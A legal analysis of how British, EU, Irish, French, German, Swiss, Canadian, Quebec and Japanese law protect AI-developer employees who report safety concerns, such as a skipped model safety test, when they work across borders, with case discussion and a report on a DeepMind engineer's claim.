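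The example shows that a decision made in Britain cannot be enough by itself. It is a less convincing reason to give such a decision little weight when the employer is British and English law governs the contract. As in *Garvey*, the place where the employer decides to retaliate matters much less than the place where the employee works.

Jeffery, however, could bring his claims in Britain even though he lived and worked in Bangladesh. They included a claim of retaliation for whistleblowing. His employer was the British Council, a public body, and English law governed his contract. The first tribunal had overlooked his entitlement to a Civil Service pension, a tax adjustment to his pay and the public nature of his employer. This exception offers limited hope to the staff of private AI developers, who do not have Civil Service pensions or a public employer.

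A more recent case, *Margetson v Mishcon de Reya LLP* (2025), is closer to their position. The Employment Tribunals refused to hear a British solicitor's claim that his London law firm had mistreated him for whistleblowing. He had been a salaried partner in the firm's Singapore branch, under a contract that chose English law and provided for arbitration in London. The firm's board in London had closed his Singapore practice in 2024.

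Margetson listed 34 factors in favour of Great Britain. The judge found that many of them followed from his being a partner in a London firm, such as the use of London's billing system, the firm's training programme and the annual meeting he had to attend. "He does not get the credit twice," the judge wrote of one of them. Over four years Margetson had worked in the London office for only 11 days, mainly to attend meetings and make contacts.

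The two sides appeared to agree that whistleblowers have weaker protection in Singapore than in Britain, but the judge held that this was legally irrelevant. In *Dhunna v CreditSights* (2014), the Court of Appeal had reasoned that Parliament cannot have meant to exempt expatriates from the general rule whenever local law is less favourable to them. This is a sensible reading of the Act, because the inquiry is about connections, but it means that an employee can fall outside British law and have little protection anywhere else.

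The result might have been different if Margetson had spent more time in London. The judge contrasted his case with that of Bates van Winkelhof, a solicitor who worked mainly in Tanzania but spent 78 days over 11 months in her firm's London office. Because she worked partly in Great Britain, the Court of Appeal did not require her to show that her connections with Britain outweighed those with Tanzania. No fixed number of days in Britain qualifies someone for this easier test.

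Margetson also worked in a fairly self-contained office, under a manager in Singapore. An AI researcher abroad whose team and manager are in London could argue that their job is much more closely tied to Britain. This could matter for Google DeepMind's staff abroad. But the argument would be weaker if a local Google company employed the researcher, because Lord Hoffmann thought the Act was very unlikely to cover someone working abroad for an employer based outside Great Britain.

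### When the manager is abroad

Since 2013, British law has allowed whistleblowers to sue colleagues who retaliate against them, as well as their employer. The Court of Appeal called Britain an outlier in this respect, and in *Bamieh* it limited how far such claims reach abroad.

Maria Bamieh was a British prosecutor whom the Foreign and Commonwealth Office had sent to an EU mission supporting the justice system in Kosovo. She alleged that her manager, Jonathan Ratel, had started a series of investigations into her because of her disclosures, and that Catherine Fearon, an adviser to the head of the mission, had recommended suspending her. The Foreign Office employed all three under English law. It accepted that the tribunal could hear Bamieh's claim against it, so the appeal concerned only whether the Act applied to what Ratel and Fearon had done.

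The Employment Appeal Tribunal had let her sue them, mainly because all three worked for the British government under similar contracts. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It looked at the relationship between the colleagues and considered their common employer "little more than happenstance". They had never worked together in Britain. The government had sent them to the mission separately, and they met only through their jobs there. Ratel had replaced a manager whom the Foreign Office had not sent, and he reported to a Czech superior.

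The usual rule for non-contractual wrongs also supported the decision. It applies the law of the place where the damage occurs, which pointed to Kosovo. The judges also feared that the mission would become difficult to run if each country's staff were covered by their own country's whistleblowing law.

If managers in California demote the London researcher for asking about the missing safety test, *Bamieh* does not settle whether the researcher can sue them. *Court of Appeal rules on liability of overseas co-workers for whistleblowing* (2019), an analysis by the law firm Lewis Silkin, points out that everyone in the case was based overseas, so it remains unclear what happens when the whistleblower is in Britain and the colleague is not.

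By inference, the researcher's position looks better than Bamieh's. The developer deliberately put the researcher and the managers on the same project, so their relationship is no coincidence. The researcher also suffers the harm in London, so the usual choice-of-law rule would point to English law.

But the Act's rule on colleagues applies to "another worker" of the same employer, and the Court of Appeal treated a common employer as necessary. The British subsidiary employs the researcher, while the managers probably work for the Californian parent, so the rule may not cover them. The Act also covers agents who act with the employer's authority, and the researcher could argue that the subsidiary had made the managers its agents by letting them run its staff. *Bamieh* did not test that argument. Even if it succeeded, the researcher would need another way to bring the managers before a London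 tribunal, because section 15C deals with claims against employers.

A claim against the subsidiary is much safer, especially after a dismissal. In *Ravat*, the Supreme Court allowed an employee's claim against the company that employed him, even though a manager in Cairo who worked for another company in the group had decided to make him redundant. A developer therefore cannot avoid British law merely by having someone in California decide whom its British subsidiary will dismiss.

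Protection against smaller acts of retaliation is less certain. If a manager at the parent company writes an unfair review, the subsidiary may deny that its own worker or agent was responsible. Under the Act, an employer is normally liable for a colleague's retaliation unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. But the Court of Appeal left the trial to decide whether the Foreign Office was liable for Ratel's and Fearon's conduct, and Lewis Silkin considered it unclear whether an employer is liable for acts by a colleague whom British law does not reach. If it is not, the London researcher could suffer a detriment for which no one is liable.

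### The DeepMind engineer's claim

An AI engineer who worked for Google DeepMind in London has brought a whistleblowing claim without making his name public. Booth (2026) reported in the Guardian article *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested* that the engineer handed out flyers around the company's offices accusing Google of providing military AI to forces committing genocide. He also emailed colleagues about Google's 2025 decision to drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and urged them to join a union.

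Foxglove, a campaign group that supports him, reports in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) that he is claiming unfair dismissal, discrimination against his belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes, and whistleblowing detriment. For the whistleblowing claim, he argues that he was trying to alert colleagues and management to Google's failure to meet a legal obligation to prevent genocide. He says that human resources staff discouraged him from criticising the new policy or linking Google to the war in Gaza, and that the company dismissed him after he distributed more flyers and posters.

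In *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*, a Google spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the engineer's account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that the company would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or debating constructively within its policies. According to Booth, Google concluded after a series of meetings that the engineer had resigned, but the engineer denies this. The date of the dismissal is also uncertain, since Foxglove puts it in October 2025 and both news reports put it in September.

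The filing of the claim became public on 20 May 2026, and no ruling or other later step is known. He worked in London, so the place of work should cause him little difficulty. He will probably find it harder to show that he made a protected disclosure. The Act protects disclosures of information that a worker reasonably believes tends to show a breach of a legal obligation or another listed wrong. A flyer stating what Google supplies, and to whom, might qualify, but one reading "Is your paycheck worth this?" looks more like protest. The tribunal may also have to decide whether flyers for colleagues count as a report to the employer, and whether he could reasonably believe that a duty to prevent genocide applied to a company.

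Victoria Woodall, who worked in Google's UK sales and agencies team, has also brought a claim against the company in London. She says it retaliated after she reported a manager's inappropriate conduct. Google accepts that her report was whistleblowing but denies that her redundancy was retaliation, according to HRreview's *Google employee claims redundancy followed harassment report*. The engineer, by contrast, may have to prove that he blew the whistle, that Google retaliated against him for it, and that Google dismissed him at all.

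### Reform after the July 2025 review

In July 2025 the government published a review it had commissioned from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton on how well the whistleblowing framework works. The review gathered evidence but did not change the rules. Later that year, Parliament passed the Employment Rights Act 2025, which makes clear that a report of sexual harassment can be a protected disclosure. The Act did not introduce a general rule on whistleblowers who work abroad or on managers based there.

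Parliament could provide a fixed rule, as it did in section 196 before 1999. This would be more predictable than a list of 34 factors, but it might exclude unusual employees such as Jeffery, whom the present test protects.

### The same facts under British and American law

British judges weigh a job's connections with Great Britain, while American judges applying section 806 ask where the employment relationship is located. In practice, the place of work matters most under both tests, and citizenship and decisions made at head office don't count for much.

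American and British law could still produce different results. Suppose Margetson had been an American citizen working in Singapore for a listed Californian company, with a contract under Californian law, instead of working for a London law firm. *Garvey* would count heavily against him, but the Californian contract would help, as it did in *Smith v. Coupang*. He might therefore have had at least an arguable case under American law, whereas the British judge thought the answer in his actual case was "very clear".

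An employee like Ravat, who lived in Britain while working in Libya, would probably do better in British courts than in American ones. British judges openly apply a less demanding test to commuters. American courts have not said whether living in the United States would make a job abroad "intertwined" enough to count as domestic, and Ravat's principal worksite was in Libya.

The London researcher easily meets the British test because the job is in London, even though the managers are American and the model runs on servers in California. A contract that names Californian law should not change this, because under section 204 of the Act it does not matter which law governs the employment. The same is broadly true of an American whom the developer has moved to London to work but who still has a contract with the Californian parent. That employee could sue the parent in London under section 15C,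 without relying on the uncertain argument from *Smith v. Coupang*. None of this settles whether the Act allows them to report the missing safety test.

However, agreeing to a transfer could weaken the researcher's protection. Under *Lawson*, tribunals consider where an employee is working at the time of the dismissal. If the researcher reports the missing test from London, moves permanently to San Francisco and then loses the job there, British law probably won't cover the dismissal just because the report was made in London.

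## Whom the EU Whistleblower Directive protects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that whistleblower laws in all 27 EU countries must meet. The Dublin safety analyst can rely on the Irish law that implements it. A colleague in San Francisco probably cannot, even if the developer has broken EU law, although no court seems to have decided this question.

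### Common standards, national laws

A directive requires member states to achieve a result, and each state writes the necessary rules into its own law. A whistleblower who sues a private employer relies on national law, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on one. National judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The deadline for the national laws was 17 December 2021. Five weeks earlier, most governments admitted they would miss it, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the sixth meeting of the Commission expert group* (2021). All 27 had passed a law by the end of 2024, most of them late, according to WeMoral's *EU Whistleblowing Directive*. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, fined several states for the delay. In a guide for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, Koivula and Koch note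 that the Commission found shortcomings in several states' laws in 2024, including in the measures against retaliation.

A person must meet three conditions to qualify for protection.

1. They learned of the breach through their work, in a setting where someone could retaliate against them for reporting it.
2. They had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope. An honest mistake does not cost them protection, and their motives are irrelevant.
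3. They used an accepted route, which means a report inside the organisation, a report to a public authority or, in limited circumstances, a public disclosure.

The Directive encourages people to report internally first but does not require it, so an employee may go straight to an authority. Going public is riskier because the Directive protects it only under certain conditions. It protects someone who goes public after reporting to an authority if nobody took appropriate action in time, usually within three months. It also protects someone who goes public because they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would probably not deal with the breach effectively.

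The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. It also covers conduct that is formally lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules, and breaches that are very likely to happen. It does not override the rules on classified information or lawyers' confidentiality, and it excludes much of defence procurement.

### The people and the protections

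The list of covered persons is long:

- employees, including part-time, fixed-term and agency staff;
- self-employed contractors, and anyone working under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier;
- shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees, paid or unpaid;
- former staff, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment;
- people who help a whistleblower in confidence, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer retaliation at work.

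Wilson and colleagues wanted American legislators to explicitly name contractors, advisers and interns, nearly all of whom the Directive already covers. Someone in Paris whose formal employer is an employer of record would also qualify, either as an employee or as a person working for a supplier.

The definition of retaliation is equally wide and includes poor performance reviews, a forced change of workplace, financial loss and blacklisting across an industry. Any act or omission in a work-related context counts, whether by the employer or someone else, if a report prompted it and it causes unjustified harm. In principle, this includes an unfair review by a manager at the parent company, for which British law may provide no remedy.

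The most valuable protection may be the reversed burden of proof. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and whoever caused it must prove "duly justified grounds". In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive, an employer subject to these rules would have to prove its reason for the dismissal. It might still succeed, particularly if it had recorded performance problems before the report.

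Whistleblowers are also entitled to full compensation and, where appropriate, temporary relief while their case continues. They are not liable for breaking a confidentiality duty if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Article 24 forbids any agreement or employment policy that waives or limits these rights, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. A developer therefore cannot use an employment contract to remove the Dublin analyst's protection.

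### Reports about breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* presents this article alongside recital 172, part of the Act's introductory explanation, which explains that the Directive applies because such people "should be protected under the Union law".

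Article 87 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. There was some reason to doubt this date because the EU had just amended the Act. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 87. The version published by the Council of the EU (2026) confirms 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application, and the new dates apply to other provisions. The amendments that the European Union printed in its Official Journal change no article between Article 77 and Article 95. A marked-up copy of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also shows no change to Article 87.

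In November 2025 the Commission launched a tool for reporting AI Act breaches to its AI Office, but warned that the Directive would protect people who reported such breaches only from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). An employee who used the tool before that date would have needed another basis for protection, such as reporting a breach of product safety or data protection rules.

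Even now, Article 87 may not work equally well in every country. The Directive defines much of its scope by listing EU laws in an annex. Some later laws, including the Digital Markets Act of 2022, amended the Directive directly, but the AI Act is not among the amending acts listed in the consolidated text of December 2024. A country that copied the list into its own statute may therefore have to add the AI Act, and Koivula and Koch expected some countries to be late in doing so. In such a country, a whistleblower could argue that Article 87 applies anyway because it is part of a regulation, which takes effect without national legislation. The employer could answer that Article 87 only refers to a directive, and that a directive cannot bind a private company. The whistleblower's argument fits the purpose of Article 87 better, but relying on it would be risky for an employee.

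### Does protection follow the AI Act abroad?

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Act also binds foreign providers of AI systems, the finished products that people use, when people in the EU use the system's output. A developer that builds a model in San Francisco and sells it in Dublin therefore has duties under EU law. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market.

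An engineer in San Francisco may learn that their employer, an AI developer, is breaking EU law. If the company dismisses the engineer for reporting this to the AI Office, it is unclear whether the Directive would protect them. No Court of Justice judgment or Commission guidance appears to settle the question.

The Directive's text gives the engineer a reasonable basis for claiming protection. Article 4 covers people who work "in the private or public sector" and learned of a breach through their work, and it does not specify where they must work. In the recitals, EU legislators called for protecting "the broadest possible range" of people, whether or not they are EU citizens. Article 87 of the AI Act is just as general. EU courts also do not apply a presumption against extraterritoriality in the same form as American courts do.

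However, the recital is about nationality, and a rule that protects an Indian citizen working in Dublin need not protect anyone working in India. Article 4 also takes its definition of a worker from the EU treaty's rules on free movement, which mainly concern people who move between member states. The Court of Justice has occasionally applied those rules to work outside the EU. In *Boukhalfa* (1996), it held that EU law protected a Belgian employee of the German embassy in Algiers from discrimination because her employment kept a sufficiently close link with the EU. Her contract was made under German law and gave German courts jurisdiction over disputes. An engineer with a Californian employer and a Californian contract has no comparable link.

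The Directive's purpose more clearly supports protection abroad. Legislators wanted whistleblowers to supply information that helps authorities enforce EU law, and they justified protection on the grounds that whistleblowers depend economically on their employers. Both reasons apply fully to the engineer in San Francisco. If most of the people who understand a model work in California, a law that protects only staff in Europe will leave many of the best-informed witnesses unprotected.

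A similar argument failed in *Garvey*, where it concerned American investors, and in *Smania*, where it concerned the British public. The argument is stronger here because the Directive explicitly aims to improve the enforcement of EU law, whereas the D.C. Circuit thought that section 806 focused on the employment relationship. But it does not show which country should provide the protection. The Directive imposes its duties on member states, and it has no rule that assigns an engineer in California to Ireland, France or any other state. Unless one of the 27 national laws applies, the engineer has no court in which to sue anyone under the Directive.

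Commentators who think that protection extends abroad have not dealt with this difficulty. In Ethisphere's *Implications of the EU Whistleblower Directive*, a compliance expert considers employees outside the EU "arguably in-scope" if they raise concerns about a multinational with operations there. She reasons that the Directive covers any behaviour affecting EU residents, but the Directive's articles contain no such rule. Koivula and Koch propose a narrower test that protects someone outside the EU if they have an EU employment contract. This is more plausible, but they cite no authority for it, and it depends on how European courts treat cross-border contracts.

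### Which country's law, and which court

EU courts use the Rome I Regulation of 2008 to find the governing law of a contract. It applies in every member state except Denmark. Under Article 8, an employer and employee may choose the law of any country, but the choice cannot take away protections that the employee would otherwise have had and that the parties are not allowed to contract out of. To find out what those are, a court works through these rules:

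1. It normally applies the law of the country in which, or from which, the employee habitually works. A temporary posting abroad does not change this country.
2. If there is no such country, it applies the law of the place where the business that hired the employee is located.
3. If the contract as a whole is more closely connected with another country, that country's law applies instead.

If the Dublin analyst's contract named Californian law, an Irish court would still apply the mandatory protections of Irish employment law, because the analyst habitually works in Ireland. Those protections would also continue during a six-month posting to San Francisco, provided that the analyst was expected to return. A developer in Europe therefore gains little by choosing foreign law for its employment contracts.

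Article 9 adds an exception for overriding mandatory provisions, which are rules that a country regards as so crucial to its public interests that its courts apply them whatever law governs the contract. A whistleblower could reasonably argue that protection for people who expose breaches of EU law is among these few rules. The argument helps only someone who can bring a case before a court in the EU.

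The Brussels I Regulation, revised in 2012, determines which employees can sue in a member state's courts. Employees may sue an employer based in a member state either in that state or where they habitually work. If the employer is based outside the EU, employees can still sue it in the member state where they habitually work. An employer with a branch in a member state also counts as based there for disputes arising from the branch's operations. A contract signed before the dispute cannot take these options away. The Dublin analyst could therefore sue in Ireland even if the Californian parent were the formal employer.

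The San Francisco employee, by contrast, works in California for a Californian company, so neither regulation leads to an EU court or a member state's law, unless the dispute somehow arose from a European branch. A Californian court would not apply Rome I.

The hardest case is an engineer who works in San Francisco but has a contract with the Irish subsidiary under Irish law. The engineer could sue the subsidiary in Ireland, and Koivula and Koch's test suggests that they would win protection. But choosing Irish law does not remove the limits written into Irish statutes. Whistleblowers who lose their jobs in Ireland normally claim under the Unfair Dismissals Act 1977, which generally excludes people who ordinarily work outside the country, with exceptions for some who live or are domiciled in Ireland. The engineer could reasonably ask the court to interpret this exclusion narrowly in light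 of the Directive, but the contract alone does not guarantee protection.

### Ireland, France and Germany

Member states may give whistleblowers more protection than the Directive requires, and the three countries have done so to different degrees.

| | Ireland | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Protected Disclosures Act 2014, amended from January 2023 | "Sapin II" law of 2016, amended from September 2022 | Whistleblower Protection Act, in force since July 2023 |
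| What people may report | Breaches of most legal obligations, and dangers to health or safety | Crimes, breaches of law, and threats to the general interest | Crimes, some lesser offences, and breaches of listed German and EU rules |
| Sharing a reporting channel within a group | Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share resources | Companies with fewer than 250 workers may pool their procedures | A parent company may run the channel for its subsidiaries |

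The second row probably matters most for staff at an AI developer. An employee in Paris or Dublin can report a serious danger without identifying a broken rule, while one in Munich generally needs to point to a breach listed in the German statute. Colleagues in different EU countries who send the same warning about the same model could therefore have different protection.

Irish law is also unusual in letting anyone who suffers harm because of a protected disclosure sue whoever caused it, including someone who works for another company in the employer's group. The Dublin analyst could in principle sue a manager at the Californian parent, though an Irish court would first have to accept jurisdiction over someone in California. In Britain, the rule on harm by colleagues covers only workers and agents of the same employer.

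### One reporting channel for a whole group

Multinationals usually prefer a single reporting channel, run from head office. The Directive requires every private legal entity with 50 or more workers to have a channel, and the Commission interprets this to mean that each subsidiary of that size needs its own. According to the German law firm Oppenhoff (2021), the Commission issued two statements in June 2021, after large companies asked whether a central system was enough. In the second, which the exchange operator Euronext quotes, the Commission said that the provision "leaves no room for interpretation".

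According to Clifford Chance's *Is this the end of group wide whistleblower systems and central investigations* (2021), the Commission's reason for requiring local channels is that a channel works better when it is close to the whistleblower. The parent may still offer a central channel in addition to the local one. A subsidiary with 50 to 249 workers may use the parent's staff to investigate, but it must give the whistleblower feedback itself. Crowell & Moring's *Whistleblowing a guide to compliance part 5* adds that larger subsidiaries may not use the parent's staff in this way.

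Proximity is a good reason when the problem is local, such as a bribe paid by a sales office. It is less convincing for an AI developer, because managers at the parent company make the main safety decisions and the head of an Irish subsidiary may be unable to change them. The Commission partly recognised this. Crowell & Moring report that it allows some flexibility when a problem affects several companies in a group and solving it requires a cross-border response beyond the subsidiary's power. A missing safety test in California seems to qualify. But the people at head office who would receive the report may be close to the managers who skipped the test, so the analyst still benefits from a local alternative.

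German legislators rejected the Commission's view and treated the parent as a third party that may run a subsidiary's channel, while the subsidiary remains responsible for stopping the breach. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer. Until it does, a developer with large subsidiaries in several member states would be safest with a channel in each subsidiary.

Small offices may have no reporting channel, because a subsidiary with 30 employees is usually below the threshold. The law firm Freshfields concluded that the European branches of a non-EU company also appear to be exempt from the duty to set up one, because a branch is not a separate legal entity. It gave the French branch of an American bank as an example, and thought the legislators had probably not intended this result.

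Employees' right to protection is separate from the employer's duty to set up a reporting channel. Someone in a small office or branch can still report directly to an authority. According to the Commission's minutes, a subsidiary's worker who uses the parent company's central channel also keeps their protection. A developer's failure to set up the right channel therefore does not defeat its employees' claims.

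### The Dublin analyst's position

The Dublin analyst is clearly a covered person. They work in Ireland for an Irish company, learned of the missing safety test through their job, and can sue in Ireland whatever their contract says about governing law. They may report to the Irish subsidiary, through the parent's central channel or directly to an Irish authority. If the developer then dismisses them, it must prove that the report was not the reason. An Irish adjudicator can award up to five years' pay for the dismissal, but the analyst normally has only six months to complain.

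It is still uncertain whether the analyst's report qualifies. The AI Act applies only if the developer has put the model on the EU market. If the model is available only in the United States, or only to the developer's own staff, the analyst may have no breach of the Act to report. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether risks from purely internal use would qualify. Breaking a public promise does not necessarily breach the Act either. The analyst does not have to be certain that the report falls within the law, but does need reasonable grounds to believe it.

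Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act offers a second basis for protection that does not depend on the AI Act. It covers breaches of legal obligations wherever they occur and whichever country's law applies, as well as dangers to anyone's health or safety. The analyst could therefore report a suspected breach of Californian law by managers in San Francisco and still be protected under Irish law. The report would be stronger if it explained what harm the test was meant to detect and why the analyst thought that harm was likely, because an untested model is not necessarily dangerous.

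## Protection in Switzerland, Canada and Asia

The Zurich researcher knows as much about the missing safety test as the Dublin analyst, but has no whistleblower statute to rely on. Switzerland is outside the European Union, and its parliament has repeatedly declined to pass such a law for private-sector staff. Canadian whistleblower law protects the Montreal engineer only slightly better, although Quebec's ordinary rules on dismissal help a good deal. Staff in Tokyo and Seoul have dedicated whistleblower statutes, but these protect only reports about breaches of certain laws.

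### Switzerland's failed bills

The Swiss parliament has debated whistleblower protection since at least 2003, according to Whistleblower Network News. Rules for the public sector followed in 2011. For private companies, the government proposed changes to the Code of Obligations, which contains the general law on employment contracts. In 2015 both chambers agreed that a law was necessary but rejected the bill as too complicated, according to CMS's *New draft bill on private sector whistleblowing* (2018). The government proposed a second bill in 2018, which parliament rejected on 5 March 2020, according to the law firm MME (2020).

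Ruedi Noser, then a member of the upper house, made another attempt with a motion calling for a legal framework for private-sector whistleblowers and higher maximum fines for companies. The upper house adopted it in autumn 2023, but the lower house rejected its two points on 27 February 2024, by 125 votes to 60 and 129 to 60, according to The Swiss Times' *National Council votes against new whistleblower bill* (2024). Chambers' *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, confirms that Switzerland still has no general whistleblower law.

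Whistleblowers therefore depend on the ordinary law of dismissal. A Swiss employer that gives proper notice can end a permanent contract for almost any reason, but not for an abusive one. According to Chambers, firing someone for raising a concern would typically be abusive. An abusive dismissal still takes effect, and the employee has no right to get the job back. Article 336a of the Code of Obligations limits compensation to six months' pay. To claim it, the employee must object in writing before the notice period ends and sue within 180 days of the end of the job.

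Reporting outside the company is riskier. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court allows it only as a last resort, after internal channels have failed, because employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty. According to Huber, Ess and Ruckstuhl (2025) in *Anti-Corruption 2025*, courts weigh the competing interests in each case, whether the report went to the employer, an authority or the media.

One advantage of this approach over a statute with a fixed list of offences is that a judge could decide that a grave danger justified a report even if nobody had broken a rule. But the employee has to predict that decision before speaking, and a wrong prediction can lead to a criminal charge. In Swissinfo's *Swiss plans for whistleblowers fall short, critics say*, Zurich lawyer Simone Nadelhofer says that Swiss whistleblowers are "regularly convicted" of breaching secrecy obligations.

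The Zurich researcher would be wise to report the missing test internally first, and in writing. If the developer responds by dismissing them, the researcher can sue in Zurich and has a reasonable claim. But they would normally have to prove the employer's motive, and could win at most six months' pay. The Dublin analyst could win up to five years' pay without having to prove motive. Six months' pay may be only a small part of the loss for a researcher who also loses valuable shares, and it is unlikely to deter a large AI developer.

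If managers ignore the internal report, the researcher could argue that going to an authority had become the last resort. It is not obvious which Swiss authority could act on a decision managers made in California.

### Canada's criminal offence

Canada has a provision that sounds much tougher. Since 15 September 2004, section 425.1 of the *Criminal Code* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985) has made it a crime to dismiss, demote or threaten employees to stop them from reporting an offence to law enforcement, or to punish them for reporting one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The section covers all employees in the public and private sectors.

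However, it applies only if several conditions are met:

- The employee must give the information to someone whose duties include enforcing federal or provincial law. A report to a manager or a journalist does not qualify.
- The report must concern an offence under Canadian federal or provincial law. A broken promise is not enough, and nor is a breach of Californian law.
- The employee must believe that the employer, or one of its directors, officers or employees, has committed the offence or is committing it.

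The last condition can be hard for staff of a multinational to meet. The Montreal engineer's employer is the Canadian subsidiary, but managers at the Californian parent skipped the test. Unless those managers also hold positions at the subsidiary, or its own staff took part, the engineer's report may fail the condition because it concerns the parent company.

The ban on retaliation is broader because it covers anyone "in a position of authority" over the employee. That could include a manager at the parent company, although a Canadian prosecutor might struggle to bring someone in California to trial.

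Even an employee who meets every condition depends on a prosecutor, who must prove the employer's intention beyond reasonable doubt. The section itself doesn't provide compensation or a way to get the job back. *Blowing the whistle* (2016), by the Canadian employment law firm Levitt LLP, observed that prosecutors had rarely used the section because criminal proceedings seemed too heavy-handed for workplace disputes.

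Canada's main federal whistleblower statute, the Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act, covers the public sector, so an engineer at an AI company cannot use its procedure to complain about their own employer. Under the Act, a commissioner investigates complaints of retaliation and can refer them to a special tribunal, but most investigations end in conciliation. The Canadian Bar Association's *Employee whistleblower protections* reported that the tribunal had heard only eight cases since 2011.

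Provinces regulate most private employment in Canada, but few have general protection for private-sector whistleblowers. Levitt LLP named New Brunswick and Saskatchewan as the notable provinces that do. In a 2005 Saskatchewan case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the province's law protected a bookkeeper who had reported wrongdoing to more senior people in her own organisation. The University of Calgary's law blog, ABlawg (2025), cites this decision for the principle that whistleblower laws create an exception to an employee's duty of loyalty, but warns that this defence is not easy for employees to use.

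### What Quebec offers the Montreal engineer

Quebec's whistleblower legislation concerns public bodies. When the provincial government introduced it as Bill 87, the opposition objected that it left out private-sector employees. Section 122 of Quebec's Act respecting labour standards forbids reprisals in the private sector too, but only for particular reasons, such as using a right that the act grants, and these do not include warning about an AI model.

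Section 124 of the same act is more useful. An employee with two years of uninterrupted service can challenge any dismissal made without "good and sufficient cause", but has only 45 days to complain. The employer has to prove the cause, and the province's labour tribunal can order it to take the employee back and pay lost wages. The engineer does not need to show that the report met the conditions for a protected disclosure, or that the missing test broke a law.

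This protection does not help someone with 18 months' service, which is common in a fast-growing company. It covers dismissal, but not a poor performance review or the loss of an interesting project. The developer could also argue that an engineer who went to the press was disloyal, which might itself be good cause for dismissal.

Article 3149 of Quebec's Civil Code also lets workers who live in Quebec sue there over their employment contract, even if they signed a clause giving up that right. Article 3118 prevents a choice of foreign law from removing the mandatory protections of the place where the employee habitually works. A contract governed by Californian law would therefore not deprive the Montreal engineer of section 124's protection.

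Article 1472 of the Civil Code also gives someone who discloses a trade secret a defence to a claim for damages if the general interest outweighed secrecy, particularly for reasons of public health or safety. The disclosure need not reveal anything illegal, so the defence suits a warning about a dangerous model quite well. However, it does not protect the engineer's job.

An engineer with enough service is much better off in Quebec than under American law alone. Daramola, the Oracle project manager who also worked from Montreal, lost in the American courts because his employment was Canadian, but such employment can bring an employee within section 124. Because Daramola had resigned, though, he would first have had to persuade the tribunal that Oracle had effectively dismissed him.

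### Japan's new penalties

Japan passed its Whistleblower Protection Act in 2004 and strengthened it substantially in June 2025. The changes took effect on 1 December 2026, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *改正公益通報者保護法、12月1日施行 通報理由の解雇に刑事罰、法人は罰金3000万円以下* (2026) reported three days beforehand. It is too early to know how courts will apply them.

Japan's amended *Whistleblower Protection Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 2004) voids any dismissal or formal disciplinary measure taken in retaliation for a protected disclosure. If the employer dismisses or disciplines the worker within a year of the report, the court presumes retaliation. For reports to authorities or the press, the year begins when the employer learns of the report. A manager who breaks the rule can face up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen, and the company can be fined up to 30 million yen.

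The guidelines accompanying the amendments also treat bad performance reviews, unwelcome transfers, pay cuts and harassment as retaliation, as Baker McKenzie's *Japan 2026 guidelines update for Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) explains. But the presumption and the criminal penalties cover only dismissal and formal discipline, so a manager can still punish an engineer in these other ways with less legal risk.

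The act covers employees, agency workers, company officers, and people who left within the past year. The amendments added certain freelancers. The conditions for protection become stricter the further the recipient of a report is from the employer.

| Recipient | What the worker needs |
|---|---|
| The employer | A belief that a reportable offence has happened or is about to happen |
| An authority with power over the matter | Reasonable grounds for that belief, or a written statement that gives the worker's name and reasons |
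| The press or another outsider who could help prevent harm | Reasonable grounds and a further reason, such as imminent danger to life, likely retaliation, or no word of an investigation 20 days after a written internal report |

The amendments also bar employers from asking workers, without good reason, to agree not to make a protected disclosure, and any such agreement is void. This rule applies only to agreements made from 1 December 2026, so it does not cancel an exit agreement that an engineer signed in November. Employers also may not, without good reason, try to identify a whistleblower.

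Japan's whistleblower protection act bars employers from claiming damages for harm that a protected disclosure causes, but it has no express immunity for taking documents to prove an allegation. *資料持ち出し免責を/公益通報者保護巡り大門氏/参院消費者特委* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, reports that Mikishi Daimon, a Communist member of the upper house, called for such an immunity in a committee on 11 November. It could matter as much as the rules on dismissal for staff at an AI developer, whose proof may consist of internal test results.

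Japan protects only reports of a crime, or of conduct punishable by a civil fine, under one of about 500 listed laws, a count given in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *公益通報者保護法（平成16年法律第122号）の概要* (2026). The list includes the Penal Code and the data protection act. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties, so adding it to the list would not by itself make breaches of it reportable.

Suppose an engineer in the developer's Tokyo subsidiary learned of the missing test. If the subsidiary works for the Californian parent under a contract, the act allows the engineer to report wrongdoing at the parent too. But the wrongdoing must be an offence under a listed Japanese law, and breaking a promise about testing probably is not. The engineer might argue that the release was about to cause a crime such as negligent injury, but they would need reasons to expect harm.

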